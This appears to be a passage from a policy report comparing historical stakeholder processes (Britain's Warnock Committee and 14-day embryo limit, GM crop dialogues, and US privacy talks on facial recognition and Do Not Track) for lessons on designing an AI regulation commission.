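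Powell still needed parliamentary time, which the government would not provide. The Spectator's *Save Life and the Bill* (1985) reported that ministers were divided and most of the Cabinet had abstained. On Friday 7 June, Andrew Bowden, a Conservative MP, tried to win the bill unlimited time. But MPs first held a long debate about a by-election in Brecon and Radnor (Hansard, *Commons Sitting of 7 June 1985*, 1985). Then they presented petitions, including two from patients at Bourn Hall (1985), an IVF clinic near Cambridge, who objected to the bill. Bowden could not move his motion until 2.15 pm, shortly before Friday business normally ended. The bill never completed its stages. When supporters of a ban tried again the following year, they complained that "the tactics of the minority" had thwarted the will of Parliament.

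The researchers and their allies used the delay well. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up their own licensing authority. It had no legal power, but scientists followed its guidelines. Supporters of research also began calling the embryo a "pre-embryo" for its first 14 days, to distinguish it from an "unborn child". Infertile couples wrote to their MPs. Supporters had earlier relied on the promise of future benefits, but by 1990 the fertility doctor Robert Winston could give MPs a concrete example, a method of screening embryos for inherited disease before placing them in the womb. He argued in the press that a ban would stop such work.

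Opponents of embryo research also kept trying to legislate. A Commons motion in December 1988 cited the large majorities for Powell's bill and its successors and called for early legislation. An all-party anti-abortion group brought a similar bill to the House of Lords in March 1989.

The government finally introduced its own bill with two contradictory versions of one clause. One let the new licensing authority permit embryo research and the other did not. Britain would get a regulator for fertility treatment under either version. Ministers took no collective position and allowed a free vote. The Lords voted to allow research. On 23 April 1990, MPs rejected an amendment to ban research, by 366 votes to 195, according to The Christian Institute's *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote*. They then kept the research clause by 362 to 189, according to Hansard. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act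 became law that year. It created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) and banned research on embryos after 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever came first.

### How much the committee achieved

The 1985 vote is evidence against crediting the committee with resolving the dispute. MPs already had its report when they voted by more than three to one for a ban. Britain might well have outlawed the research if Powell had found a few more hours of parliamentary time.

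Votes for a ban fell by only 43 between 1985 and 1990, while votes against one rose by 300. Some MPs surely changed their minds, and the 1987 general election brought in new ones. But only 304 members voted in 1985, and much of the later majority probably came from people who had stayed away. The campaign for research may have done more to bring out undecided or indifferent MPs than to convert opponents.

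Delay would have achieved less without the report, though. It gave the researchers a more reassuring position to defend than freedom to do anything, and a model for the licensing authority they set up the next year. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* traces the 14-day limit to a 1979 report for the US health department, five years before Warnock's. The British committee added criminal penalties and an independent regulator, making the limit part of a proposal that a government could turn into a bill.

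In 1984, failure to agree had meant no law, which suited researchers well enough. After Powell's bill won a majority, they had to expect a ban if they did nothing, so statutory regulation became the safer course. The bill failed, but it probably did as much as the committee to make scientists want a regulator. The free votes then helped opponents accept the procedure, if not the result, because they had a clear chance to win and no party had ordered its members to vote against them.

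### Whether the line was arbitrary

Critics on both sides complained that no moral difference separates an embryo of 13 days from one of 15. Some supporters of research concluded that scientists should continue for as long as they could keep an embryo alive, while opponents concluded that they should never start. Both sides also accused the committee of avoiding the central question of whether an embryo was a person, which they thought it had to answer before deciding what protection an embryo deserved. The philosopher John Harris also objected to the weight that Warnock gave to public feeling, since not every feeling is a moral one.

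The committee had already conceded that development is continuous and that no single stage marks where research must stop, but it wrote that "some precise decision must be taken" to calm public anxiety. Warnock argued more generally that a society needs some barriers, even if its members would put them in different places. She thought the law should set a minimum that people can live with, and anyone could privately hold to a stricter standard. Cavaliere defends the limit on similar grounds, arguing that the government wanted a policy the public could trust, while the critics were judging it as moral philosophy.

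This answers the charge of arbitrariness fairly well. A voting age of 18 doesn't mark a sharp boundary either, but a country still needs a voting age. It does less to answer the complaint about personhood. A law that allows destructive research for 14 days has rejected, explicitly or not, the view that an embryo has a child's rights. Kenneth Clarke, the health secretary, was more candid in the 1990 debate, saying that for anyone who thought a human being existed from fertilisation, "that must be the end of the matter". The committee found a rule that most people could accept, but the rule was not neutral between their views.

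### The limit begins to bind

The settlement lasted. In December 2000, MPs voted 366 to 174 to allow embryo research into degenerative diseases, as New Humanist reported, but kept the 14-day limit. A later parliamentary review of the Act found that Warnock's foundations "were still sound", in the words of a *BioNews* article. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* notes that almost every country whose regulations specifically permit embryo research now uses some version of the limit.

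For most of that time the 14-day limit did not restrict scientists' work. They could keep embryos alive for only about seven days until 2016, when teams in Britain and the United States reached 12 or 13. Laboratories now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, so pressure to change the law has grown. In 2024 the HFEA recommended extending the limit to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Scientists can study development after about 28 days using tissue donated from miscarriages and abortions, but they know little about the two weeks before that.

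On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent British ethics body, recommended a legal maximum of 30 days. A limit of 30 days rather than 28 would give scientists a better chance of seeing the neural tube finish closing. Researchers who wanted to go past 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for each project, and the HFEA would write that limit into the licence.

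The council's working group combined expert evidence with a public dialogue run with Sciencewise (2025), a British public-engagement programme. *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天* (许, 2026), summarising an account in the journal *Science*, reports that the group consulted 110 members of the public during an 18-month review and considered everything from a total ban to no legal limit. Participants supported a longer limit for the sake of health research but were less willing to go to 56 days, when most major organs have formed. They also wanted the law to keep a clear limit, which the group's chair, Sarah Devaney, thought had contributed enormously to public trust.

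People who choose to respond to a consultation can give a very different impression of public opinion. After an earlier HFEA consultation on changing the law, the campaign group Right To Life UK accused the regulator of ignoring "overwhelming opposition" to looser safeguards on embryo experiments. Campaigns can easily fill an open consultation with responses, so it is a poor guide to what the public thinks. But 110 people who spend time hearing about the science don't represent the public either, since most voters will never do the same.

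Opponents have not changed their position. The Christian Institute, which campaigns against embryo research, called the push for a longer limit "a moral outrage". The bioethicist Ben Hurlbut argues that useful discoveries do not by themselves justify removing an ethical boundary, since societies forbid some experiments on consenting adults that would certainly yield knowledge. Thompson describes a more moderate objection in *HFEA chief executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*, from people who accept the current rule but want more research on the first 14 days before anyone extends it.

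Carriline, Marshall and Walker warned in 1984 of a "slippery slope" on which time limits would erode once Parliament allowed any research. They were right that there would be pressure to loosen the limit, but it has held for 36 years, and Parliament has yet to decide on the new proposal.

### What an AI commission could copy

Cave's *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)* presents the report as a model for regulating other ethically charged science. Much of the committee's design would transfer to AI. A government could choose a chair with no stake in an AI company or a safety group, and hear advocates on each side as witnesses. The United States has used independent commissions before, including the one on the 9/11 attacks, and California has already asked an expert group for advice on frontier AI.

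The commission could also leave aside whether AI is likely to destroy humanity and ask what developers should have to do before they train or release a model. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely may still support testing for dangerous abilities, just as people with different views of the embryo supported licensing. Printed dissents would suit such a commission, because an advocate of banning superintelligence and an opponent of all new rules could both sign the parts they accepted, and neither could weaken the rest.

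Parliament's procedure is harder to reproduce. Members of Congress can vote against their party, but party leaders decide which bills reach the floor, and an AI super PAC may punish a vote it dislikes. The threat of a ban also backed the voluntary licensing authority. Companies that sign a voluntary pact at the White House face much less pressure to comply if the administration opposes binding rules.

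The 14-day limit is the hardest part of the Warnock Committee's approach to copy for AI. Human embryos develop on nearly the same schedule, so the number of days is a good measure of an embryo's development. AI has no agreed equivalent. Regulators can measure the computing power used to train a model, but better methods produce more capable models from the same amount. Tests of dangerous abilities more directly measure what people fear, but the results depend on which tests evaluators choose and how hard they try to draw the abilities out, so a company and its critics could dispute every result.

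The British limit was also about twice as long as laboratories could then keep embryos alive, and they took more than 30 years to reach it. An AI limit set at twice current capabilities might start to bind within a year or two, while companies were still fighting the law that created it. Warnock's committee could also recommend rules for Britain alone because foreign embryo research did not threaten the country. Opponents of AI regulation would immediately reject a commission that ignored China.

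The Nuffield Council's proposal may therefore be a better model for AI than the original rule. Congress could set an outer limit for companies, and a regulator could set a stricter one for each project as the evidence changed. The regulator would have to make contested judgements about capability, which the HFEA could avoid because its limit was a number of days, so both sides would care a great deal about who ran the regulator.

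## Two dialogues on genetically modified crops that did not settle the dispute

The Warnock Committee reported before MPs had voted on embryo research, but the two dialogues on genetically modified (GM) crops began after companies and campaigners had been fighting for years. Scientists insert genes into these crops, often to make them resist insects or survive weedkiller. By 2001 American farmers were growing them widely, and the two sides there disagreed about how thoroughly the government should check new ones. In Britain nobody grew them commercially, and the government had to decide whether to allow it.

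The British dispute was the more bitter of the two. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) describes how it grew while officials were still dealing with the "mad cow" crisis of the 1990s, which had damaged trust in their advice. Retailers took a GM tomato paste off their shelves. Activists attacked government farm trials meant to measure how GM crops affected wildlife. In 2001 an official advisory commission recommended a public debate, and in 2002 the government agreed and promised to listen.

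### How GM Nation? worked

An independent steering board, chaired by Professor Malcolm Grant, named the debate GM Nation? and ran it. The board's members came from all sides. They included Paul Rylott, who chaired the biotechnology industry's lobby group. The Five Year Freeze, which wanted a moratorium on GM crops, also had a seat, according to GMWatch's *GM debate results due*. Separate teams reviewed the science and the economics.

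The board started with nine workshops, eight of them for people with no involvement in the dispute, to find out what ordinary citizens wanted to ask. The main debate ran for six weeks in June and July 2003, and anyone could come to its meetings. About 1,000 people attended six large events around the country. Local authorities and other big organisations hosted about 40 more meetings, and voluntary groups held over 600. The organisers put total attendance at 20,000. They received more than 36,000 completed questionnaires, about half through the website.

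To check whether these volunteers were typical, the board recruited 77 members of the public from a broad range of backgrounds and put them in ten closed groups. Each group met twice. In the two weeks between meetings, the members looked into GM on their own and kept diaries of what they found.

The board could not afford an independent evaluation, so Rowe and colleagues offered to do one for free. They had to prompt the board to write down its objectives, and they received the list only after the first workshop. They thought most of the objectives, such as being "innovative", were too vague to measure.

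### Who turned up

Questionnaire respondents were mostly hostile to GM crops. GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003), a campaign site's reprint of part of the official findings, shows that 54 percent never wanted GM crops grown in Britain and only 2 percent would accept them whatever the circumstances.

Just after the debate ended, the evaluators had the polling company MORI ask a representative sample of 1,363 people the questionnaire's attitude questions. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that only 36 percent opposed GM food, 13 percent supported it, and 39 percent did neither.

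| Percentage who agreed that | GM Nation? questionnaires | Representative survey |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough is known about long-term effects on health | 93 | 85 |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13 | 56 |
| GM crops could benefit consumers, for instance through cheaper food | 14 | 45 |
| GM crops could benefit the environment, for instance through less use of chemicals | 14 | 44 |

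The general public worried about health nearly as much as the people who filled in the questionnaires, but was three or four times as likely to see benefits. The open debate therefore reflected people's worries accurately but greatly overstated how many had made up their minds. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making*, found "considerable ambivalence" alongside outright opposition and recommended that such exercises routinely include a representative survey. Another remedy is to select participants at random, as in a citizens' assembly.

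The industry's lobby group said that campaigners had orchestrated nearly 80 percent of the questionnaires, and that a statistical analysis of the answers proved it. Grant rejected the accusation, according to GMWatch's *Britain delivers overwhelming verdict*. The official analysis had classed 47 percent of respondents as "implacably opposed" to GM and 32 percent as "somewhat opposed", a total of 79 percent, so the industry seems to have counted everyone with broadly hostile answers as part of a campaign. Similar answers don't show that anyone organised them. The organisers had read a random sample of 200 free-text answers and found only three that shared the same wording. That is decent evidence against mass copying, although it can't rule out that campaigners urged their supporters to respond. The same check would be nearly useless in a consultation on AI regulation now, because a campaign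 could have an AI model write thousands of different responses.

Rylott sat on the steering board and did not formally dissent from its report, but after the report was published he dismissed the debate, saying that "public meetings do not equal public opinion". The statement was correct, but he and the board could have addressed the problem when they designed the debate.

### Whether debate hardens opinion

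One of the official report's main conclusions was that the more people engaged with GM, the harder their attitudes became. Part of the evidence was that the most hostile respondents were also the most involved in the debate. But people who already oppose GM have more reason to go to a meeting about it, so this comparison can't show that the meetings caused the hostility.

The 77 recruits are better evidence, because they did not volunteer out of interest in GM. They were at first more open-minded than the volunteers and grew more worried about the risks as they learned more, though they were still more willing to accept that GM might have some benefits. Friends of the Earth, which campaigned against GM crops, concluded that no silent majority favoured them. That is probably true, but 77 people are too few to support precise conclusions, and nobody controlled what they read at home. The official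 evaluation, quoted in GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*, called the board's analysis "methodologically worrying" and its final report "over-hasty and under-resourced".

National polls moved the other way. Ipsos found that opposition to GM food fell from 56 percent in February 2003 to 46 percent in June and 36 percent after the debate, while the share who neither supported nor opposed it rose from 25 to 39 percent. Half of the fall came before the debate was far along, so it can't be credited to the debate. But the figures suggest that ordinary people's views were still quite open to change, even though the organisations had fixed positions.

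The open meetings were a poor way to reach those people. Respondents with no fixed position on GM made up only 12 percent of the questionnaires, and they participated least in the debate's other activities. Of those who had been to a GM meeting before, 80 percent said the debate had not changed their views. About a third of first-time attendees said they had changed their minds at least a little. A convener who starts late can still find people willing to reconsider, but has to recruit them. The same probably applies to AI regulation, since few Americans vote on the issue.

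### What the government decided

In March 2004, Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, announced that the government would oppose the GM beet and oilseed rape in the farm trials but agree in principle to one herbicide-tolerant maize, subject to conditions (Hansard, 2004). The decision followed the results of the trials, which scientists had published after the public debate closed. Participants had therefore discussed GM crops for six weeks without the evidence that ministers would rely on most.

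John Whittingdale, for the Conservatives, asked what the point of the debate had been if the government ignored it. He also told the House that it had shown 90 percent of the public to be against growing GM crops, but the respondents were self-selected, so the figure could not be applied to the public as a whole. Beckett answered that the advisory commission had never meant the debate to be a referendum. She was right, and the questionnaires would have made a very poor one. However, Grant says in Open University's *GM* that he had expected ministers to take what they heard into account when they decided. Nobody had settled beforehand what that would involve.

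The vague promise was only part of the difficulty. Most respondents thought that GM technology was driven more by profit than by the public interest, and that it interfered unacceptably with nature. Approval depended on whether each crop was safe for health and the environment, so even a minister who took these views seriously would have had trouble fitting them into the decision. Pidgeon (2004), one of the evaluators, asked how policymakers should weigh streams of evidence "which have different decision criteria", and the government had no answer ready.

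Rowe and colleagues judged that the debate had only a minor influence on policy. Beckett promised a compulsory code of practice to keep GM and other crops apart, and said that the GM industry would have to fund any compensation to farmers who lost money. Both measures addressed worries that people had raised in the debate, but the code was based on separate advice from the advisory commission.

Opponents of GM crops still got most of what they wanted. Three weeks later Bayer, the only company with permission to grow the maize, dropped its plans, saying government constraints had made the crop uneconomic (Times Higher Education, *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK*, 2004).

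### The Pew forum

The American dialogue did not include the public. The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology, which a charitable foundation had set up as a neutral party, convened about 20 people in May 2001 to negotiate reforms to federal oversight. Professional mediators ran the meetings, and no federal agency was a member. Of the 18 members who stayed to the end, four came from biotechnology companies such as Monsanto and DuPont, five from consumer and environmental groups, four from farming and ranching, two from food companies and three from universities (Uchtmann 2004, *Agricultural Biotechnology Regulation*).

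Members had to accept at the outset that biotechnology products would keep coming and that the public needed credible regulation of them. Gillis (2003) reported in the Washington Post article *No deal on biotech food* that the organisers deliberately left out environmental groups that thought the technology inherently wrong or dangerous, and libertarians whose only complaint was too much regulation. Leaving them out should have made a deal easier to reach, though they would have been free to attack it.

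The forum had far more time and money than GM Nation? gave its participants. The organisers planned five meetings, but the members held eleven over two years, as well as at least 46 smaller meetings and calls. They consulted nearly 100 outside experts. According to Gillis, the forum cost about $2 million.

By the second meeting, members were drafting a description of a good regulatory system, which the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *The Stakeholder Forum on Agricultural Biotechnology* (2003) reproduces. Under the draft, regulators would have enough legal authority and money. They would assess a product's risks first and generally not consider its benefits until it had met a basic standard of safety. They would treat similar products alike, however they were made, unless the method itself raised special concerns. These are substantive commitments, and the ones on safety and on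 similar products would have pleased different sides. But the members never formally adopted the draft. It also called for "adequate legal authority" without specifying whether regulators already had it, and the talks later ended over that question.

### Why Monsanto could prefer no deal

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a voluntary system for GM foods. A company chose its own safety tests and sent the agency a summary, and the agency wrote back that it had no further questions. Consumer and environmental groups, several of the academics and at least some food companies wanted Congress to ban new GM foods until the FDA had certified them as safe. Monsanto led the resistance and preferred to adjust the existing system. The forum was confidential, so this account comes mainly from people who spoke to Gillis anonymously. Roger West, a cattle rancher on the forum, confirmed on the record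 to BioWorld that members could not agree whether to use current regulations or seek new legislation.

Uchtmann thought that the voluntary process already amounted to approval in practice, and developers had used it more than 55 times by August 2004. If so, a law making it compulsory might not have burdened Monsanto much. But Uchtmann also pointed out that nobody could predict how Congress would change a bill. A company might accept the whole agreed text and still fear the version Congress would pass. The negotiators could not remove that fear, because they could not bind Congress.

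The Bush administration gave the industry another reason to hold back. It was suing the European Union at the World Trade Organization over restrictions on GM crops, and planned to argue that American regulation was adequate. A joint call for tougher American rules would have undermined that argument. Carol Tucker Foreman of the Consumer Federation of America said afterwards, "our timing was atrocious".

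The two sides tried a compromise in which they would seek administrative changes first and, if those failed, go to Congress together. The consumer and environmental groups wanted the fallback legislation spelled out in detail, and Monsanto's side refused. This probably ended the proposal for good reason, since a vague promise to support some future law would have been worth very little to the groups that wanted one.

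Monsanto had little reason to accept a deal, since its crops would stay on the market under existing rules. No agency had set a deadline after which it would write a rule itself. Food companies had more to gain from a deal because they feared losing foreign customers who distrusted GM ingredients, but they could not secure one on their own because any member of the forum could block an agreement.

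Its rules went further and let a majority publish its own report only if every member agreed. They also said that the forum would explain its members' disagreements on important issues where they didn't reach consensus. Instead, the members published a description of their process, because they decided that an incomplete set of recommendations would not be useful. Congress therefore never officially learned that part of the food industry supported a new law, which might have been the most useful thing the forum could have told it. The Warnock Committee avoided this problem by publishing its majority's recommendations along with the dissents, and the convener of an AI forum could guarantee the same in advance.

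### What lasted

Organisers of both dialogues argued that they had been worthwhile without settling anything. *The origins of the debate*, by Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues from the GM Nation? evaluation team, credits GM Nation? with generating wide interest and considered discussion despite its flaws. Participants in the large meetings mostly enjoyed them and thought they were run fairly. In the MORI survey, 77 percent of the public thought similar debates would be very or fairly useful for other new technologies. However, people may like being consulted and still gain little influence from it.

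Mike Rodemeyer, who directed the Pew Initiative, told BioWorld that the talks had helped "to reduce polarization", and members said they had built new relationships. The talks may well have reduced affective polarisation (how much members disliked each other) without much changing issue polarisation (how far apart their positions were). But nobody seems to have measured either, and Rodemeyer was judging his own project.

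The members agreed to consider meeting again in 12 to 18 months. In April 2004 the Initiative published *Issues in the Regulation of Genetically Engineered Plants and Animals*, which offered a range of options and noted that opinions varied on whether anything needed to change. A decade later AGree, a much larger American dialogue, reached consensus on four areas of policy after three years of meetings with more than a thousand agricultural leaders. On genetic modification it concluded that it could only be a forum for discussion, according to The Hagstrom Report's *AGree reaches consensus on many issues, but not GMOs* (2014). The relationships from the Pew forum may have helped with smaller matters, but they did not resolve the main dispute. The FDA's 2024 guidance on gene-edited plants still relied on voluntary consultation.

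An accident affected the rules more than the forum did. In 2000, StarLink, a GM corn that regulators had approved only for animals, turned up in human food. The following year, the Environmental Protection Agency made companies that sold insect-resistant corn hire outsiders to survey whether farmers were following the agency's planting rules. Gregory Jaffe, a consumer advocate on the forum, expected that another crisis could bring a swift public backlash. The risk of a similar backlash gives AI companies a reason to negotiate before an accident, but only if they think one is likely.

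The British government later asked the Food Standards Agency to lead another GM dialogue, according to British Ecological Society's *Come back GM*. In 2015 a committee of MPs called for Britain to regulate crops by their traits instead of the technique that produced them. Its chair, Andrew Miller, said in a statement reprinted in Innogen's *New House of Commons Report on GM Crops* (2015) that European opposition to GM crops rested on "values and politics, not science". GM Nation? had recorded those values at length twelve years earlier, and Miller treated them as a reason to discount the opposition.

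The law has since changed for gene editing, which can alter a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. A 2023 Act exempts gene-edited plants in England from the GM rules if traditional breeding could have produced the same changes. EU negotiators agreed on a similar exemption in December 2025. Both schemes keep the stricter rules for crops with genes from unrelated species, the kind that worried people most in 2003. The reforms resulted much more from the new technique, and in England from leaving the EU, than from either dialogue. Neither scheme requires shops to label food from the exempted plants, although Beckett told Parliament in 2004 that customers wanted labelling so they could make their own choices.

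## Online privacy talks that broke down over facial recognition and Do Not Track

Monsanto could let the Pew forum fail because its crops would stay on the market anyway. Technology companies were in much the same position in the 2010s, when two bodies asked them to write voluntary privacy rules with their critics. The United States had no general consumer privacy law. The Obama administration had published principles called the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights and hoped Congress would enact them. Meanwhile, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, brought companies and advocates together to turn the principles into codes of conduct. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, had already begun talks on a browser signal called Do Not Track.

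### A stranger on a public street

The facial recognition talks opened in February 2014. Their goal, according to NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, was a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct". No company had to adopt the code, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, could act against any that publicly adopted it and then broke it.

Facial recognition software measures a face and compares the result with stored measurements, so a company with enough labelled photographs can identify a stranger by name. Advocates wanted a general rule, with exceptions, that companies must get people's permission first. The Christian Science Monitor pointed to an earlier version of this idea in a 2012 FTC report, which described a hypothetical app for identifying strangers and recommended restricting it to people who had chosen to use the service.

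The talks broke down over a narrow question. The advocates asked the industry to agree that a company needs permission to identify people by name and track them on a public street if they have never heard of the company, and the industry would not. In June 2015, after 16 months and a dozen meetings, all nine privacy and consumer advocates who had taken part throughout withdrew, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Consumer Federation of America. In a joint statement published by the digital rights group EFF (2015), they complained that industry members could not agree on any concrete scenario that required consent.

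Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, gave the industry's practical objection in Politico's *Facial recognition talks in turmoil as privacy groups bail*. He said people should be able to control the sharing of their facial data, but that getting consent in advance each time would be onerous. His objection is fair for some versions of the general rule. On the street, though, a company has no relationship with passers-by and no easy way to ask them, so requiring consent comes close to a ban. The advocates probably intended that effect, which is probably also why the companies rejected the rule.

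Alvaro Bedoya, a privacy scholar at Georgetown University who took part in the talks, blamed the trade associations. He said in CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* that most leading companies already asked customers before turning on facial recognition, partly because Illinois and Texas required consent. He thought the associations could be more stubborn than their members because they had no customers to lose. But The Register's *In your face, US citizens! Govt can’t save you from corporate eyes* (2015) notes that, by Bedoya's account, Facebook and Microsoft also rejected the advocates' proposal. Companies that already asked for consent may still have been unwilling to commit to always doing so.

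*Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw from the NTIA* (Grant, 2015) gave the Consumer Federation's simpler explanation, that companies had no incentive to accept anything that might constrain their business. This accounts for both the companies' refusal and the associations'.

### What the remaining members published

The remaining participants met three more times and finished in June 2016. NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* mostly "encouraged" companies to take steps such as publishing their policies, considering whether people had enrolled voluntarily, and giving people some control over the sharing of their facial data with outside companies that did not already have it. The document did not cover security uses, such as spotting shoplifters, and it contained no consent rule. It encouraged companies to post notices only on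 premises they controlled, so it did not call for any notice to people on the street.

The FTC would have had little to enforce, because a company can hardly break a promise when it has only been encouraged to consider something. The outcome also closely matched what the industry had been ready to accept a year earlier. Just after the walkout, Szabo told the New York Times (*Consumer Groups Back Out of Federal Talks on Face Recognition*) that the remaining members could agree on transparency, notice, data security and control over sharing.

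Szabo called the result proof that "stakeholders from different worlds" could come together. The Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) said the one good thing about the document was that it helped make the case for legislation.

### A signal that websites could ignore

When a browser loads a page, it sends requests to the website and often to outside companies, such as advertising networks, whose material appears on the page. Do Not Track adds a short line to each request. A "1" means the user prefers not to be tracked, and a "0" means the user allows it. If the user has made no choice, the browser leaves the line out. The signal blocks nothing, so it works only if the recipient decides to honour it. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), the final specification,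 defined the format but left it to other documents to define how websites had to respond.

The W3C group began work in September 2011, after FTC staff had backed Do Not Track and the main browser makers had taken it up. Tene and Hughes (2014), in *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, used interviews with participants to reconstruct the process. At a preparatory workshop, people chose between definitions of tracking by humming for the one they preferred. One participant complained that billions of dollars were at stake and the method was to see who hummed louder.

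W3C's *ISSUE-5* (2011), an entry in the group's list of open questions, records the central disagreement. Some members thought tracking meant following everything a user does, including what a shop records about visitors to its own website. Others thought it meant following a user from one company's site to another's. A broad definition would have affected nearly every website, while a narrow one would have mainly affected advertising networks and data brokers. The chairs did not settle the wording until December 2013, when they chose roughly the narrower definition, but it relied on terms the group had not yet defined.

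Members also disagreed about technical facts. Shane Wiley of Yahoo argued that a company could separate data from a person's real identity by hashing identifiers, which means replacing them with scrambled codes. The computer scientists Edward Felten and Jonathan Mayer replied that such data remained personal as long as somebody could work out whose it was. Discussion should help with factual questions like this, but Mayer complained that the W3C had no way to make each side produce its technical experts.

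### The default setting and the departures

Advertisers had joined the talks expecting Do Not Track to be off unless a user turned it on. Most people never change a default, so advertisers were willing to honour the signal. In 2012 Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send it by default. Internet Explorer had more than half the desktop browser market. Every participant whom Tene and Hughes interviewed, on both sides, called the decision a disaster for the talks, and one said that "there was no trust left".

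Microsoft's critics argued that a signal nobody had chosen to send didn't show what users wanted. Fairfield (2013), in *Do-Not-Track as Default*, argued instead that turning on Do Not Track by default was the most effective way to let people achieve their privacy preferences. Both arguments have some force, because a default of "off" doesn't show what users want either. The final specification required a deliberate choice, as the advertisers wanted, although choosing a browser designed for privacy could count as one.

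In 2013 the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of advertising trade groups, proposed its own text. Companies would have kept less detail about the specific pages a user visited but could still have collected and used general interests such as travel, according to Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013). The working group's chairs rejected the proposal in July. One of them, the law professor Peter Swire, left in August to join a presidential review of surveillance, and the alliance left in September. In the alliance's withdrawal letter, Mastria (2013) wrote that the working group could no longer produce a workable solution. The alliance also accused Swire of rejecting its efforts "out of hand". In a message that Hobaugh (2013) quoted on the working group's mailing list, Swire replied that the alliance had picked the most convenient excuse for leaving.

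The group carried on for more than five years. It finished the technical format, but few companies used it as the specification intended. The W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 because, as Jia (2019) wrote in the official notice, "adoption has not proceeded".

### Why the companies could wait

No law would have followed if either set of talks failed. Kaminski (2016), in *When the Default Is No Penalty*, argues that this is why NTIA struggled to get serious participation from industry, and that companies might even see the process itself as the source of penalties. The FTC could take action against a company that adopted a code and then broke it, but refusing to adopt one carried no new risk. Voluntary AI commitments agreed at the White House have a similar weakness unless Congress is likely to act.

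Under those conditions, consensus rules favour whoever prefers the status quo. The W3C did not require unanimity for consensus, but it treated a majority vote as a last resort. Mayer recalled the early chairs saying that they needed agreement from the companies that tracked users, the browser makers and the people who represented users. Each group could therefore block a standard. Without one, advertisers could go on collecting data, while advocates would not get the protection they had come for. In negotiated rulemaking, a legal deadline can make delay harmful to both sides.

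Companies could also put far more people and time into the talks. By March 2014 the Do Not Track group had 99 participants from 42 organisations, plus seven experts invited by the chairs, only three of whom were privacy advocates. Large companies paid more than $68,000 to take part, and large non-profits paid $7,900. The group had held 105 conference calls of about 90 minutes each, nearly four full working weeks in total, and eight meetings that lasted several days. Company lawyers and lobbyists did this as part of their jobs, while the invited experts paid no fee but received no pay for their time.

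Mayer thought advertisers packed the group mainly to stop it from agreeing on anything they disliked. If any single member could have vetoed a decision, advertisers would have needed only one seat to do that. But nobody knew exactly what counted as consensus, so having more members helped. A large staff could also reopen old questions faster than a few volunteers could close them. Small companies had the same trouble as the advocates, and some industry participants complained that a few multinationals had captured the group.

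Industry did more than stall. Browser makers and advertising networks wanted different things, and Mayer saw hints of concessions from advertisers when browsers seemed likely to start blocking their technology. Advocates also gave ground when Microsoft's default seemed likely to end the talks. Outside pressure, even without a legal threat, could therefore move both sides. But such pressure works best when the parties can avoid the threat by agreeing, and advertisers could not be sure that a compromise with the advocates would reverse Microsoft's default. Microsoft had announced it on its own, for what one participant took to be an advantage over Google.

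### What a walkout can achieve

The two walkouts had different effects because each side had a different kind of influence. The advertising alliance spoke for many of the companies that would have had to honour the signal, so its exit made advertisers less likely to adopt whatever the working group produced, even though some of the associations on the alliance's board stayed, according to Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group*. The privacy groups could withhold only their approval, and Bedoya said that without them NTIA would be running an "industry" process.

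An NTIA spokeswoman thought leaving would hurt the groups' cause, according to TechZone360's *Facial Recognition Talks Break Down Over Marketing Opt-In* (2015). The groups did lose any chance to improve the 2016 text, but they probably gave up very little, because they had failed to get agreement on the street case in 16 months. Leaving also meant that nobody could claim they had accepted the weak recommendations. EFF, a small organisation with lawsuits and campaigns to run, also said staying was no longer an effective use of its resources.

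The walkout did not produce the federal privacy law that several of the groups wanted. An Illinois state law achieved more by letting people sue companies that collected their facial data without consent. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle such a case, and the following year it shut down the system that recognised people in users' photographs. The Illinois law gave the advocates a good alternative to the talks, though it directly protected only a small part of the country.

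### The case for voluntary talks

Defenders of these processes say that the alternative was usually nothing, since Congress was deadlocked. They also expect companies to know more than regulators about fast-changing products, and to comply more readily with rules they helped write. NTIA's earlier talks on mobile apps, which produced a code for short privacy notices in 2013, offered some support for this view. Verizon's *How the NTIA convened a multi-stakeholder group to draft a mobile app* celebrated the agreement between trade associations and groups that included the ACLU. Wasch, who led a software trade association, took the agreement as evidence that the two sides could avoid "burdensome, costly regulation".

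Companies that adopted the app code only had to tell users what data they collected. Grant's organisation rejected even this, because it thought the notices could mislead people. In 2014, Tene and Hughes still could not tell which companies would adopt the code. As with Illinois's rule on video interviews, the parties found it much easier to agree on notifying people than on limiting what companies could do.

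The talks had some educational value. Mayer, otherwise a severe critic, thought the W3C group had been very good at uncovering the issues and measuring how far apart the sides were. An Interactive Advertising Bureau executive said in Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices* that 28 months of dialogue had left advertisers better informed about what consumers expect, though any such learning had little visible effect on the text they endorsed.

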